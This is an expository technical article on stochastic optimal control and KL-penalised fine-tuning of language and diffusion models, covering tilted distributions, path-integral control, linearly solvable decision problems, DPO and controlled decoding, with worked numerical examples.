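# What stochastic optimal control theory can and cannot say about steering learned generative systems

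## A controlled random process and its exact solution

Stochastic optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system that moves partly at random. The task is to find the rule for pushing on the system that gives the best result on average, counting a penalty for each push. The textbook examples are physical, such as a rocket that must reach its target on little fuel or a robot crossing a room on unreliable wheels. The modern theory dates from the 1950s, when Richard Bellman and Lev Pontryagin worked out its two main methods. Machine-learning researchers have since applied the same mathematics to generative models, which are neural networks trained on data to produce text, images or molecules.

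The theory applies because a generative model builds its output in random steps. A language model extends a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A diffusion model starts from an array of pure Gaussian noise and gradually removes the noise, usually with some fresh randomness at each step. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, treat each denoising step as a decision in a control problem. The partial output at each step is the state of the process. The whole sequence of states is a path, and the rule that gives the distribution of the next step in each state is a policy. The pretrained network, before any steering, is the base model p, and p(x) is the probability that it ends at the finished output x.

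Developers steer such a model because they want outputs that score well on some reward r(x), a number given to the finished output. Often a further network supplies that number, having learned to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Maximising the reward alone goes badly. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the optimum then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring sequence, and this remains true if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They list experiments from translation to code generation in which researchers saw fluency and diversity fall for this reason. The usual remedy charges the new model for leaving the base model. Writing q for the distribution of the fine-tuned model's outputs, the developer maximises

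J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q || p).

E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. KL(q || p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(x)/p(x)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If q discards half of the base model's probability and keeps the rest in its old proportions, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats. β (beta) sets the penalty per nat, so a small β lets the reward dominate. This is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences, and some earlier work on language models called it KL-control.

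### The optimum over finished outputs

If q may be any distribution at all, a few lines of algebra solve the problem. Define the tilted distribution

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(r(x)/β)].

Each output keeps its base probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward, and Z rescales the total to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) + β log p(x) = β log p*(x) + β log Z. The objective is the average under q of r(x) + β log p(x) − β log q(x), so substitution turns it into

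J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q || p*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum, its score is β log Z, and every other q scores lower by β KL(q || p*). Both *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) give this identity for language models.

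Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, and take beta equal to 1.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.414 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.788 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.119 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.689, and dividing it by Z gives the fifth. Output C has the highest reward by far, yet the optimal model produces it only about one time in eight, because the base model rarely does. The mean reward rises from 0.32 to 0.82. The KL divergence from the base model is about 0.30 nats, which leaves a penalised score of 0.52, the logarithm of Z. The unchanged base model scores 0.32, which is 0.20 lower. A model that always produces C gets a reward of 3 but has a KL penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats, so it scores −1.6, much worse than the base model. Halving beta changes the three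 probabilities to roughly 0.10, 0.31 and 0.59, and the KL divergence rises to 2.2 nats.

The identity holds for any model q, good or bad, however it was trained, under two conditions. Z must be finite, which any bounded reward guarantees, and q must not produce outputs to which the base model gives probability zero, since the divergence would then be infinite. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* justifies comparing methods by penalised return on the ground that return is a linear function of the divergence from the optimal policy. We can therefore rank two fine-tuned models with the same base, reward and beta by their divergence from p* without knowing p*. Calculating the divergence itself is harder because it requires Z, an average over everything the base model might produce.

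The optimality claim requires more, since it lets q range over all distributions. A network of fixed architecture can represent only some of them, and Korbak and colleagues note that the target may lie outside that set. Perfect training would then reach the representable model with the smallest KL(q || p*), which would still differ from the target.

### From finished outputs to single steps

The tilted distribution describes finished outputs, whereas a model acts on unfinished ones. It has to decide, halfway through a sentence or an image, how to change its next step. Control theory supplies that rule, and its cleanest form is in continuous time. Let time run from 0 to 1, with X_0 the starting state and X_1 the finished output. The base model moves by

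dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dB.

The drift b is the average direction of the next small step, σ is the size of the noise, and B is Brownian motion, a supply of independent Gaussian shocks whose variance over a stretch dt is dt. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, put both diffusion models and flow models (close relatives that normally add no noise after the start) into this form. They build the drift from the score, the gradient of the log-density of noised data, which a diffusion model learns in training. Steering adds a control u, a change to the next step that depends on the current state:

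dX = (b + σu) dt + σ dB.

The problem is to choose u so as to minimise

E[ ½ ∫ |u|² dt + g(X_1) ], with terminal cost g(x) = −r(x)/β.

The squared term looks like a fuel bill, and for a rocket it would be one. Its meaning for a generative model comes from Girsanov's theorem, a result on how the probability of a path changes when the drift changes. Over a short time dt, and with σ a single number for simplicity, the base step is Gaussian with mean b dt and variance σ² dt. The steered step has the same variance and a mean shifted by σu dt. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which here comes to ½|u|² dt. Adding up the steps gives

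KL(steered paths || base paths) = E[ ½ ∫ |u|² dt ].

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact relation between control effort and divergence from the base model. The logarithm of the ratio of path probabilities is the effort term plus a term linear in the noise, which averages to zero under the steered process. Average control effort therefore equals the KL divergence from the base model, measured over whole paths. Multiplying the cost by −β gives the objective of the previous section, expected reward minus β times a KL divergence.

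The divergence between paths is never smaller than the divergence between finished outputs, and it can be larger because many denoising paths may end in the same image. For a language model the two are equal, since the path and the finished text contain the same information.

### Why the equation becomes linear

Bellman's method works backwards from the end. Let V(x, t) be the lowest expected cost still to come when the process stands at x at time t. Multiplied by −β it is the value function in units of reward: the best penalised result attainable from that partial output onward. Over a short interval, the best plan pays for its immediate effort and then continues from wherever it lands. Written out to first order in dt, this requirement is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

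−∂V/∂t = min over u of { ½|u|² + (b + σu)·∇V + ½σ²∇²V }, with V(x, 1) = g(x).

The minimum over u is easy, since the bracket is quadratic in u. It gives u* = −σᵀ∇V, a push in the direction in which the future cost falls fastest. (The transpose matters only when σ is a matrix.) Putting u* back leaves

−∂V/∂t = b·∇V + ½σ²∇²V − ½σ²|∇V|².

The square in the last term makes this equation nonlinear, and solving it on a grid is hopeless in more than a handful of dimensions. An image has hundreds of thousands. But now write V = −log ψ. The second derivative of the logarithm produces a term +½σ²|∇ψ|²/ψ², the square produces −½σ²|∇ψ|²/ψ², and the two cancel. What remains is

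−∂ψ/∂t = b·∇ψ + ½σ²∇²ψ, with ψ(x, 1) = exp(r(x)/β).

This is linear in ψ, and it contains no control at all. The function ψ is the desirability of a state, the exponential of the value function divided by beta. The equation is the one that any conditional average obeys under the base process, a fact known as the Feynman–Kac formula, so its solution is an average over the base model's own continuations:

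V(x, t) = −log E_base[ exp(−g(X_1)) | X_t = x ].

The desirability ψ of a partial output can be estimated by letting the unsteered base model finish it many times and averaging the exponentiated rewards of the results. The optimal control, u* = σᵀ∇ log ψ, pushes the state in the direction in which ψ grows fastest. Finding it requires no search over policies, because ψ can be computed from samples of the uncontrolled process. However, an accurate estimate often needs a large number of completions.

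The solution can be checked by hand in a simple case. Let the base process be Brownian motion from zero, with b = 0 and σ = 1, so that the finished output is a standard normal number, and let the reward be a times the output. The desirability is then exp(ax/β + a²(1 − t)/(2β²)), and the optimal control is the constant a/β. The steered output is normal with mean a/β and variance 1, the same distribution that results from tilting the standard normal density directly. The effort, a²/(2β²), equals the KL divergence of the steered distribution from the standard normal.

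Optimal control sometimes delays choosing between targets. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, by Hilbert Kappen, analyses a particle that must pass through one of two narrow slits, at +1 and −1, while subject to noise of variance ν per unit time. While more than 1/ν units of time remain, the optimal control steers towards the midpoint, because noise will probably carry the particle towards one of the slits without control effort. It commits to a slit only later. Without noise, the optimal control steers towards one slit from the start. Averaging over possible continuations produces this delay automatically, whereas a rule that always steered towards the nearest high reward would miss it.

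*From information theoretic dualities to Path Integral and Kullback Leibler control* (Theodorou, Dvijotham and Todorov) reaches the same answer without Bellman's equation. It starts from an inequality for any two distributions over paths, which is the shortfall identity with its nonnegative remainder dropped, and then uses Girsanov's theorem to turn the divergence into quadratic effort. This derivation has the advantage of not assuming a smooth value function at the outset. It also shows that each path's probability under the steered process is its base probability multiplied by exp(r(X_1)/β) and divided by the desirability of the starting point. If the start is fixed, as a prompt is, the finished outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly, and the path divergence equals the output divergence. This can fail if the start is random, like the initial noise of a diffusion model, because the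 divisor then varies from one start to another.

### Where the formula came from and what it requires

The result has several origins. Schrödinger used the logarithmic change of variables in the early days of quantum mechanics, and Kappen credits Wendell Fleming with bringing it into control theory in 1978. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, traces another line of work through attempts in the 1960s to 1980s to derive quantum mechanics from random motion. That work led to Itami, who in the early 2000s computed controls for noiseless systems by random sampling. Kappen (2005), in *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, treated inherently noisy systems, and his version, path-integral control, is the one that machine-learning papers cite. Probabilists had meanwhile proved a closely related statement, the Boué–Dupuis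 formula, for bounded functionals of Brownian paths. *On Some Extensions of the Boué-Dupuis Variational Formula* (2024) extends it to many other kinds of noise. *An FBSDE Approach to the Two-Dimensional Abelian-Higgs Model* (2026), a paper on quantum field theory, gives a self-contained proof that the optimal control exists and is unique when the base drift is zero.

Control engineers know the formula for its restriction as much as for its power. In Kappen's general setting the control enters through a matrix B and costs ½uᵀRu, while the noise has covariance ν. The quadratic terms cancel if and only if some number λ satisfies

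ν = λ B R⁻¹ Bᵀ.

Noise must enter through the same channels as the control. If the control matrix B is the identity, the noise covariance must also be inversely proportional to the control cost. The penalty on control is then low in noisy directions and high in quiet ones, and no control is allowed where there is no noise. *Suboptimal Stabilizing Controllers for Linearly Solvable System* (2015) describes the condition as a limit on how an engineer may design the control penalty. This is a problem in robotics, because a motor's precision is no reason to penalize its use more heavily, and wind can push a drone in directions its rotors cannot. Patil finds the same limitation in every derivation of path-integral control and judges that nobody has satisfactorily removed it.

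A KL penalty meets the condition by construction. In the steered process above, control and noise pass through the same σ, so B = σ and ν = σσᵀ. When control effort is measured in units of reward, R is β times the identity matrix, and the condition holds with λ = β. Beta therefore plays the role of temperature in physics. The developer of a generative model can choose a penalty that meets the condition, whereas a rocket's fuel use is determined by the rocket. Divergence from the base process is such a penalty because it automatically penalizes a given push less in directions with more noise. If the developer instead uses another penalty, such as one on each edited word or a different measure of distance between distributions, the exponential formula generally fails.

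The same problem arises when the sampler has no noise. Developers commonly run flow models as a deterministic map from starting noise to a finished image. With σ = 0, the control term σu vanishes from the equation. Changing the drift directly does not help, because the base process gives the altered path probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a noiseless sampler with this penalty has no effect, since the starting noise already determines the output. A language model that always emits its most probable token has the same problem. With flow models, a developer can avoid it by adding noise during generation and correcting the drift so that the distribution at each moment stays the same, though the choice of noise matters a great deal.

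### The guarantees worth asking for

The mathematics so far identifies the best model for a given base model, reward and beta, but an alignment researcher wants assurances about an actual network. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, calls current alignment methods empirically effective but theoretically fragile, and asks whether anyone can guarantee mathematically that a model will not behave harmfully. For the tilted distribution, part of the answer is that any output with positive base probability and a finite reward keeps positive probability, so a finite penalty makes harm rarer but never impossible. Suppose the base model produces some harmful kind of output once in a thousand tries, and the reward for it is 10 points below the reward for everything else. The optimal model produces it about once in 22 million tries at beta 1, and about once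 in 7,400 at beta 5. Excluding it completely requires a reward of minus infinity, which is in effect a filter.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail, and we need guarantees against both. The target distribution may not reflect what people want, or the trained model may not match the target.

The researcher would want a proof that training converges to the target p*, or at least a computable bound on the remaining KL(q || p*). The computation must also be feasible, which is far from guaranteed when the desirability depends on outputs as rare as C in the table, or much rarer. Because a real network makes a small error at every step, the researcher would also want a bound on how much those errors can grow over a thousand tokens or fifty denoising steps.

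The most pressing concern about the target p* is that the reward r may only approximate what people value. The exponential magnifies errors in the reward, so at beta 1 a mistaken bonus of 3 points multiplies an output's odds by about 20. It would be useful to know how much true value p* can lose for a given error in r, and whether capping the divergence from the base model also caps the harm. The tilt is also optimal for each prompt separately, but training covers only a sample of prompts, so a guarantee for a deployed system would have to extend to untried prompts.

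## Language models as linearly solvable decision problems

The continuous-time derivation suits a diffusion model, whose state moves in small Gaussian steps. A language model jumps from one text to the next by adding a token, so it has no drift or Brownian motion. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) provides the corresponding theory for jumps, describing a class of decision problems whose Bellman equation becomes linear without moving to continuous time.

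### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions in a random world, the controller observes a state s at each step and picks an action from a list. The system then moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend on s and the action. Bellman's method has to compare every action in every state, because in general no formula gives the best one.

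Todorov's controller picks the distribution u(s′|s) of the next state directly, rather than choosing from a list of actions. Without control, the system follows its passive dynamics p(s′|s), and the controller incurs a penalty of KL(u || p) for departing from them. Choosing u assigns each possible next state a penalty of log(u/p), and the KL divergence is the average of these penalties under u. The controller may not use a transition that has probability zero under the passive dynamics, so it cannot jump straight to its goal unless those dynamics allow it.

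*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin with a cost of 1 for landing heads. Leaving the coin alone has an average cost of 0.50. Forcing tails every time has a control cost of log 2, or 0.69. The best controller lets heads come up 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38.

To solve the general problem, let r(s) be the reward for being in state s and let β be the price per nat. The value function V then satisfies

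V(s) = r(s) + max over u of Σ u(s′|s) [ V(s′) − β log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ) ],

where the sum runs over next states. Write z(s) = exp(V(s)/β) for the desirability, and N(s) = Σ p(s′|s) z(s′) for the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. The sum in the equation equals

β log N(s) − β KL( u || pz/N ),

by the same rearrangement that produced the tilted distribution over finished outputs. Only the divergence depends on u, and it reaches its minimum of zero at

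u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / N(s).

Putting this back and taking exponentials leaves

z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

The equation no longer contains a maximisation and is linear in z. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* gives the same derivation in terms of rewards and a temperature.

A computer solves this linear system only once. Policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary decision processes, solves a linear system of the same size each time it evaluates a policy, then improves the policy and repeats. Todorov therefore counts his whole computation as half a step of policy iteration. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, his method found shortest path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming. The solution also favours states with several routes to the goal, because the controller then has to intervene less to stay on a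 good one.

### Text generation fits exactly

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out the correspondence for language models in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far. The action is the next token, and appending it to the text deterministically gives the new state. Choosing a distribution over tokens therefore means choosing a distribution over next states, as Todorov's controller does. The base model's next-token probabilities are the passive dynamics.

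The reward usually arrives only when the text is complete. A finished text x then has desirability exp(r(x)/β), and the desirability of any unfinished text is the average over next tokens:

z(s) = Σ p(token|s) z(s + token).

If the model follows the optimal rule at every token, the probability of a finished text is the product of p(token|s) z(s + token)/z(s) over its tokens. The intermediate desirabilities cancel, leaving the tilted distribution with Z = z(prompt).

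A two-step tree illustrates the rule. The first token is A or B, and the second determines whether the ending is good or bad. A good ending has reward 2 and a bad one 0, with β = 1.

| Step | Base probability | Desirability after the step | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token A | 0.90 | 1.64 | 0.71 |
| First token B | 0.10 | 6.11 | 0.29 |
| Good ending after A | 0.10 | 7.39 | 0.45 |
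| Good ending after B | 0.80 | 7.39 | 0.97 |

The desirability of A is 0.1 × e² + 0.9 = 1.64, and that of B is 0.8 × e² + 0.2 = 6.11. Good endings rise from 17% under the base model to 60% under the optimal policy. The optimal policy still starts with A most of the time, because B is rare under the base model and choosing it often would incur a large penalty. A rule based only on the next token's reward would leave the first choice unchanged and reach 50% good endings, with a penalised score of 0.63 instead of 0.74.

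The equation has one unknown for every possible unfinished text. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* solves a model of human arm movements with about 20 million states in less than two minutes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has around 10^470 texts of length 100. That system is too large to write down, let alone solve, and a network cannot set its probabilities independently for each text anyway. In practice, the linear equation provides identities that a trained model should satisfy.

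### From the equation to training methods

Researchers brought the idea to language models under the name KL-control. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) traces it from Todorov and Kappen, through the sequence generators of Jaques and colleagues (2017), to Ziegler and colleagues (2019), whose method became RLHF. Ziegler's group mentioned the tilted optimum without deriving it, and Korbak's group supplied a proof.

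The training procedure scores each sampled text x by r(x) − β log(q(x)/p(x)) instead of r(x). This score depends on the parameters of the model q, but the extra gradient term this creates averages to zero. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm therefore works without modification.

The same optimum has a Bayesian interpretation. Shifting the reward so that its highest value is zero puts exp(r/β) between 0 and 1, so a developer could use it as the probability of keeping a sample from the base model. The kept samples follow the tilted distribution, and the desirability of an unfinished text is the probability that a base-model completion of it is kept. In the tree above, this probability is 83% after B and 22% after A. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Todorov had already noted the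 correspondence for control problems in general.

They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They cite the collapse of pure reward maximisation, and methods that work well by minimising a different divergence from a target without maximising reward. This seems a fair argument about which objective to choose, but the KL-penalised problem is still a decision problem, and the linear solution holds under either description. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β. It also does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

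Another group of methods learns values and policy together. Taking logarithms of the optimal rule gives, for every token,

β log( q*(token|s) / p(token|s) ) = V(s + token) − V(s).

Fine-tuning makes a token more likely to the extent that the token raises the value. In the tree, choosing B raises the value from 0.74 to 1.81. The increase of 1.07 equals log(0.293/0.1), the log-ratio of B's probabilities after and before fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues train on this relation with a form of soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over actions with a log-average of exponentials. The language model supplies the log-ratio, a separate network estimates V, and training reduces the squared difference between the log-ratio and the change in V along recorded answers. The method outperformed earlier ones on two sets of math problems. Because it works token by token, it can also use rewards for individual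 reasoning steps.

Adding the relation up over a whole answer removes the intermediate values:

V(prompt) = r(x) − β Σ log( q*(token|s) / p(token|s) ).

The right side must be the same for every answer, good or bad. In the tree, it is 0.74 for all four answers. A path-consistency loss squares the difference between the two sides. Because the relation holds on each path separately, the answers used to compute the loss can come from any model. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that two such losses from separate research communities are the same up to a factor of β².

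Venkatraman and colleagues, who introduced relative trajectory balance, had reported that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed parts of its target distribution in a test with 25 Gaussian clusters. Deleu's group found that the rewards along a path in that experiment did not sum to the intended final score, so the algorithm had been optimizing for a different distribution. With the reward corrected, a simple policy-gradient method recovered the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance.

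*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a whole-answer loss to mathematical reasoning and uses the network's raw outputs as its values. On six benchmarks, the method averaged 1.3 percentage points above GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. It also outperformed PPO, the older standard, with 22.5% less training time. The gains are modest, but the method needs only one sampled answer per prompt and no separate value network.

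Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the whole-answer identity in the opposite direction. Solving the tilted distribution for the reward gives

r(x) = β log( q(x) / p(x) ) + β log Z.

Any fine-tuned model q that gives positive probability to the same texts as p is thus optimal for some reward. Developers commonly assume that a person prefers x to x′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x′) − r(x))), the Bradley–Terry model. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. The developer can then fit q directly to human comparisons, with no reward network and no sampling during training. In the tree, the log-ratios of a good and a bad answer are 1.26 and −0.74, and their difference is the reward gap of 2. The comparisons constrain this implied reward only for answers like those in the data.

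A developer can also leave the base model unchanged and apply the optimal rule during generation. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to score unfinished texts, then multiplies each next-token probability by exp(V/β), where V is the score of the text with that token added. However, this V estimates the mean reward of the base model's completions. The exact rule uses β times the logarithm of the mean of exp(reward/β), which is never smaller than the mean reward and can be far larger when good completions are rare.

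Suppose two openings are equally likely under the base model, and β is 1. The safe opening always has a reward of 1. After the risky opening, one more token determines the reward, which is 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The risky opening's mean reward is 0.1, but the logarithm of its mean exponentiated reward is 5.4. The model takes the risky opening 98.8% of the time under the exact rule, and then almost always writes the rare winning token. It takes the risky opening 28.9% of the time under controlled decoding. The penalised score is 4.72 for the exact rule and 2.18 for controlled decoding.

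The mean is the right quantity for a model that steers one token and leaves the rest to the base model. Mudgal et al. define their token-level objective this way and note that it is more restrictive than RLHF's whole-response objective. When rewards vary little relative to β, the two rules nearly agree. In the two-step tree, controlled decoding yields 61% good endings instead of 60%, with almost no loss. They also used their scorer to choose among whole blocks of tokens, which matched the reward from picking the best of K complete answers while using up to ten times fewer samples. They report that a scorer for one base model works on another, but the theory gives no general reason to expect this, because the scores are averages over one particular model's completions.

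### Combining rewards

Since the equation for z is linear, solutions add. Todorov turns this into a rule for combining controllers. Take several problems with the same base model and β that differ only in the final reward r_i. If positive weights w_i satisfy

exp(r(x)/β) = Σ w_i exp(r_i(x)/β) for every output x,

then z(s) = Σ w_i z_i(s) for every unfinished text too, and the optimal policy for r is an exact mixture of the optimal policies for the r_i:

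u*(·|s) = Σ m_i(s) u_i*(·|s), with m_i(s) = w_i z_i(s) / Σ_j w_j z_j(s).

The mixing weights change with the state. In Todorov's arm model, a mixture of the controllers for two targets takes the hand to one or the other depending on where it starts, and can switch targets if something pushes the hand on the way, which a mixture with fixed weights would not do.

For text, the law is less useful than it seems, because the tilted distribution of the combined reward is a weighted average of the separate tilted distributions. A developer can get the same results by picking one of the fine-tuned models at random for each prompt and having it write the whole answer. The changing weights m_i(s) are the probabilities that each model is the one writing, given the text so far. The combined reward therefore acts as a soft "or", with each answer pursuing one of the aims.

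Developers more often want "and", which means adding the rewards. No such law holds for the sum, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. Suppose accuracy and politeness each add 2 to an answer's reward, and β is 1. After one opening, half of the completions are accurate but rude and half are polite but wrong. After another, half are both accurate and polite and half are neither. Each reward on its own gives both openings a desirability of 4.19, so the desirabilities for the summed reward can't be calculated from these values alone. They are 7.39 for the first opening and 27.8 for the second, so at equal base odds the optimal model picks the second opening 79% of the time.

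Mudgal and colleagues combine scorers for several rewards without further training. The mean of a sum of rewards is the sum of their means, so the combination is exact for their one-step objective. In this example, the mean total reward is 2 after either opening, and controlled decoding would choose each with equal probability.

### When someone else writes part of the text

The fit is exact only when the model determines the next state by choosing a token. That stops being true when a user replies, a search engine returns results or a program prints an error. The model can influence these replies only through what it wrote beforehand, but the linear equation treats them like token choices. It averages z over the possible replies, and its optimal rule multiplies their probabilities by z, as though the controller could make a favourable reply more likely by accepting a penalty.

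In the earlier example of safe and risky openings, suppose a user's reply now determines whether the risky opening earns 10. The linear rule still gives the risky opening a desirability of 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 221, against e = 2.72 for the safe one, so the model chooses the risky opening 98.8% of the time. But the model can no longer write the winning token itself, so the risky opening is worth only its mean reward, 0.1. The correct weights are exp(0.1) for the risky opening and exp(1) for the safe one, which give the risky opening a probability of 28.9%. The linear equation assigns its policy a value of 4.72, but the policy's true penalised score is −0.52, compared with 0.55 for the unsteered base model and 0.65 for the correct rule.

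Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where the error comes from. To pose a control problem as inference, we attach to each step a binary variable that is true with probability exp(r), then infer which actions are likely given that all of these variables are true. With deterministic dynamics, this solves the KL-penalised problem exactly. When the dynamics are random, conditioning on success also changes the inferred behaviour of the environment, because an episode that went well probably involved some luck. The resulting policy seeks risk because one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when the likely outcomes are terrible.

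*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this optimism as an artifact of exact inference, and the remedy as a restriction: the approximating distribution must keep the environment's true transition probabilities. For a conversation the value function then obeys a different equation depending on whose turn it is:

model's turn: V(s) = β log Σ p(token|s) exp( V(s + token)/β )

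environment's turn: V(s) = Σ P(reply|s) V(s + reply).

On the environment's turn, desirability is a weighted geometric mean of the desirabilities of the possible outcomes, whereas the linear equation uses an arithmetic mean. For the gamble, the geometric mean is 1.1 and the arithmetic mean is 221. Using the geometric mean makes the equation nonlinear in z, so the composition law and the simple average over base-model completions no longer hold in general.

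*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) places both rules in one family. The controller plans as if it could alter the replies as well as the actions, with a separate penalty per nat for each. If the penalty for altering replies is κ per nat, the value at the environment's turn is V(s) = κ log Σ P(reply|s) exp( V(s + reply)/κ ). An infinite κ gives the plain mean. A negative κ makes the controller plan for unfavourable replies, and at κ = −1 the gamble is worth 0.01. The linear equation, the solution by sampling and the composition law all appear when κ equals β, which is a risk-seeking case, so keeping them in a random environment requires a controller that is optimistic about the replies.

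How much this matters depends on the training method. A developer who weights complete transcripts, including users' and tools' replies, by exp(r/β) and then trains the model to imitate its own turns in them teaches it the linear rule. Such a model would learn to run the untested command that happened to work. Reinforcement learning on the penalised reward avoids the problem if the KL penalty covers only the model's tokens and the replies come from the real environment. The proof by Yuan and colleagues applies to deterministic environments. When replies are random, a squared residual from a single sampled reply also contains the variance of the replies' values, which training can reduce by distorting those values. Ji and colleagues mention tools in a footnote and suggest using samples to approximate the probabilities of random replies.

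Todorov recognised this restriction, a discrete form of the rule that control and noise must share the same channels, and called it a more significant limitation than the KL cost. He partly worked around it by choosing artificial passive dynamics and state costs so that every action of an ordinary decision process keeps its true cost. On a problem of when to repair a deteriorating machine, this approximation performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse. The linear method can therefore work well in a random environment when adjusted in this way, though he had no error bounds for the approximation.

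### Control of hidden activations

Some methods act inside the network instead of on its token probabilities. In RE-Control, Kong and colleagues (2024) train a value function on a language model's hidden activations, the vectors the network computes on the way to each token, and correct the activations during generation to raise this value. This is a form of optimal control, but the exponential solution does not apply. The text so far determines the activations, and randomness enters only when the model draws a token. This violates Todorov's requirement on control and noise, so any correction makes the KL divergence between activation paths infinite, as in a flow model without noise. The divergence could instead be measured on the next-token probabilities, where it is finite, but a correction to the activations can produce only some of the possible token distributions, and the optimal one,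 p(token|s) z(s + token)/z(s), may not be among them. Penalising the size of the correction instead changes the problem, and the tilted distribution is no longer the optimum.

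## Diffusion models and the bias from the starting noise

A KL penalty on whole paths leads to the tilted distribution when the starting point is fixed, such as a prompt. An image model starts from new Gaussian noise each time, so the same penalty generally leads to a different distribution.

### From noise to a sample

Diffusion and flow models learn to reverse a simple corruption of the data. Take a data point Y and an independent array of Gaussian noise N, and mix them in proportions that change with time:

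Y_t = (1 − t) N + t Y.

The mixture goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the data point at t = 1. Other models use other mixing weights, which changes the formulas but not the argument. The mixture at time t has distribution p_t. A flow model learns the velocity v(x, t), the average of Y − N over all mixtures that pass through x at time t. To generate a sample, we draw X_0 from the Gaussian and follow dX = v dt. X_t then has distribution p_t at every time t, so X_1 has the data distribution.

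The same distributions can come from a process with any amount of noise. For any noise level σ(t), the process

dX = [ v + ½σ² ∇log p_t ] dt + σ dB

also has distribution p_t at time t. The noise spreads probability out and changes the density at the rate ½σ²∇²p_t. The extra drift pushes the state towards denser regions, which changes the density at the rate −½σ²∇²p_t, and the two effects cancel. The extra drift needs no further training, since for this mixture the score ∇log p_t equals (t v − x)/(1 − t).

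These single-time distributions, or marginals, do not determine how the output X_1 depends on the starting noise X_0. If sampling adds no further noise, X_0 determines X_1 completely, but if it adds enough, the two are independent.

The cancellation is exact only for a perfect score and infinitely small steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured how well an unsteered flow model's images matched their prompts. With 200 steps, the match score was 28.5 without added noise and 28.4 with heavy noise. With 10 steps, the scores were 26.3 and 14.0, respectively.

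### Why a fixed start biases the result

Let V(x, t) again be the lowest expected cost still to come, so that exp(−V) is the desirability. The optimally steered process has the joint distribution

q(X_0, X_1) = p(X_0, X_1) exp( r(X_1)/β + V(X_0, 0) ).

The tilted distribution would have a constant in place of V(X_0, 0). Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this discrepancy the initial value function bias. It arises because every start keeps its original probability, so steering can move probability between outputs reachable from the same start but can't make a promising start more common. Developers want this when the start is a prompt, since the model should not change which questions people ask, but when the start is noise it is a side effect of where the penalty applies.

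A Gaussian example shows the size of the bias. Let X_0 and X_1 be standard normal numbers with correlation ρ under the base model, let the reward be cx, and take β = 1. The tilted distribution is normal with mean c and variance 1. Given a start x_0, the base output is normal with mean ρx_0 and variance 1 − ρ², so

V(x_0, 0) = −cρx_0 − ½c²(1 − ρ²).

The optimal control tilts this conditional distribution by exp(cx), which raises its mean by c(1 − ρ²). Averaged over starts, the output has mean c(1 − ρ²) and variance 1. The shift is 75% of the intended amount when ρ is 0.5, 19% when ρ is 0.9, and zero with a deterministic sampler, where ρ is 1.

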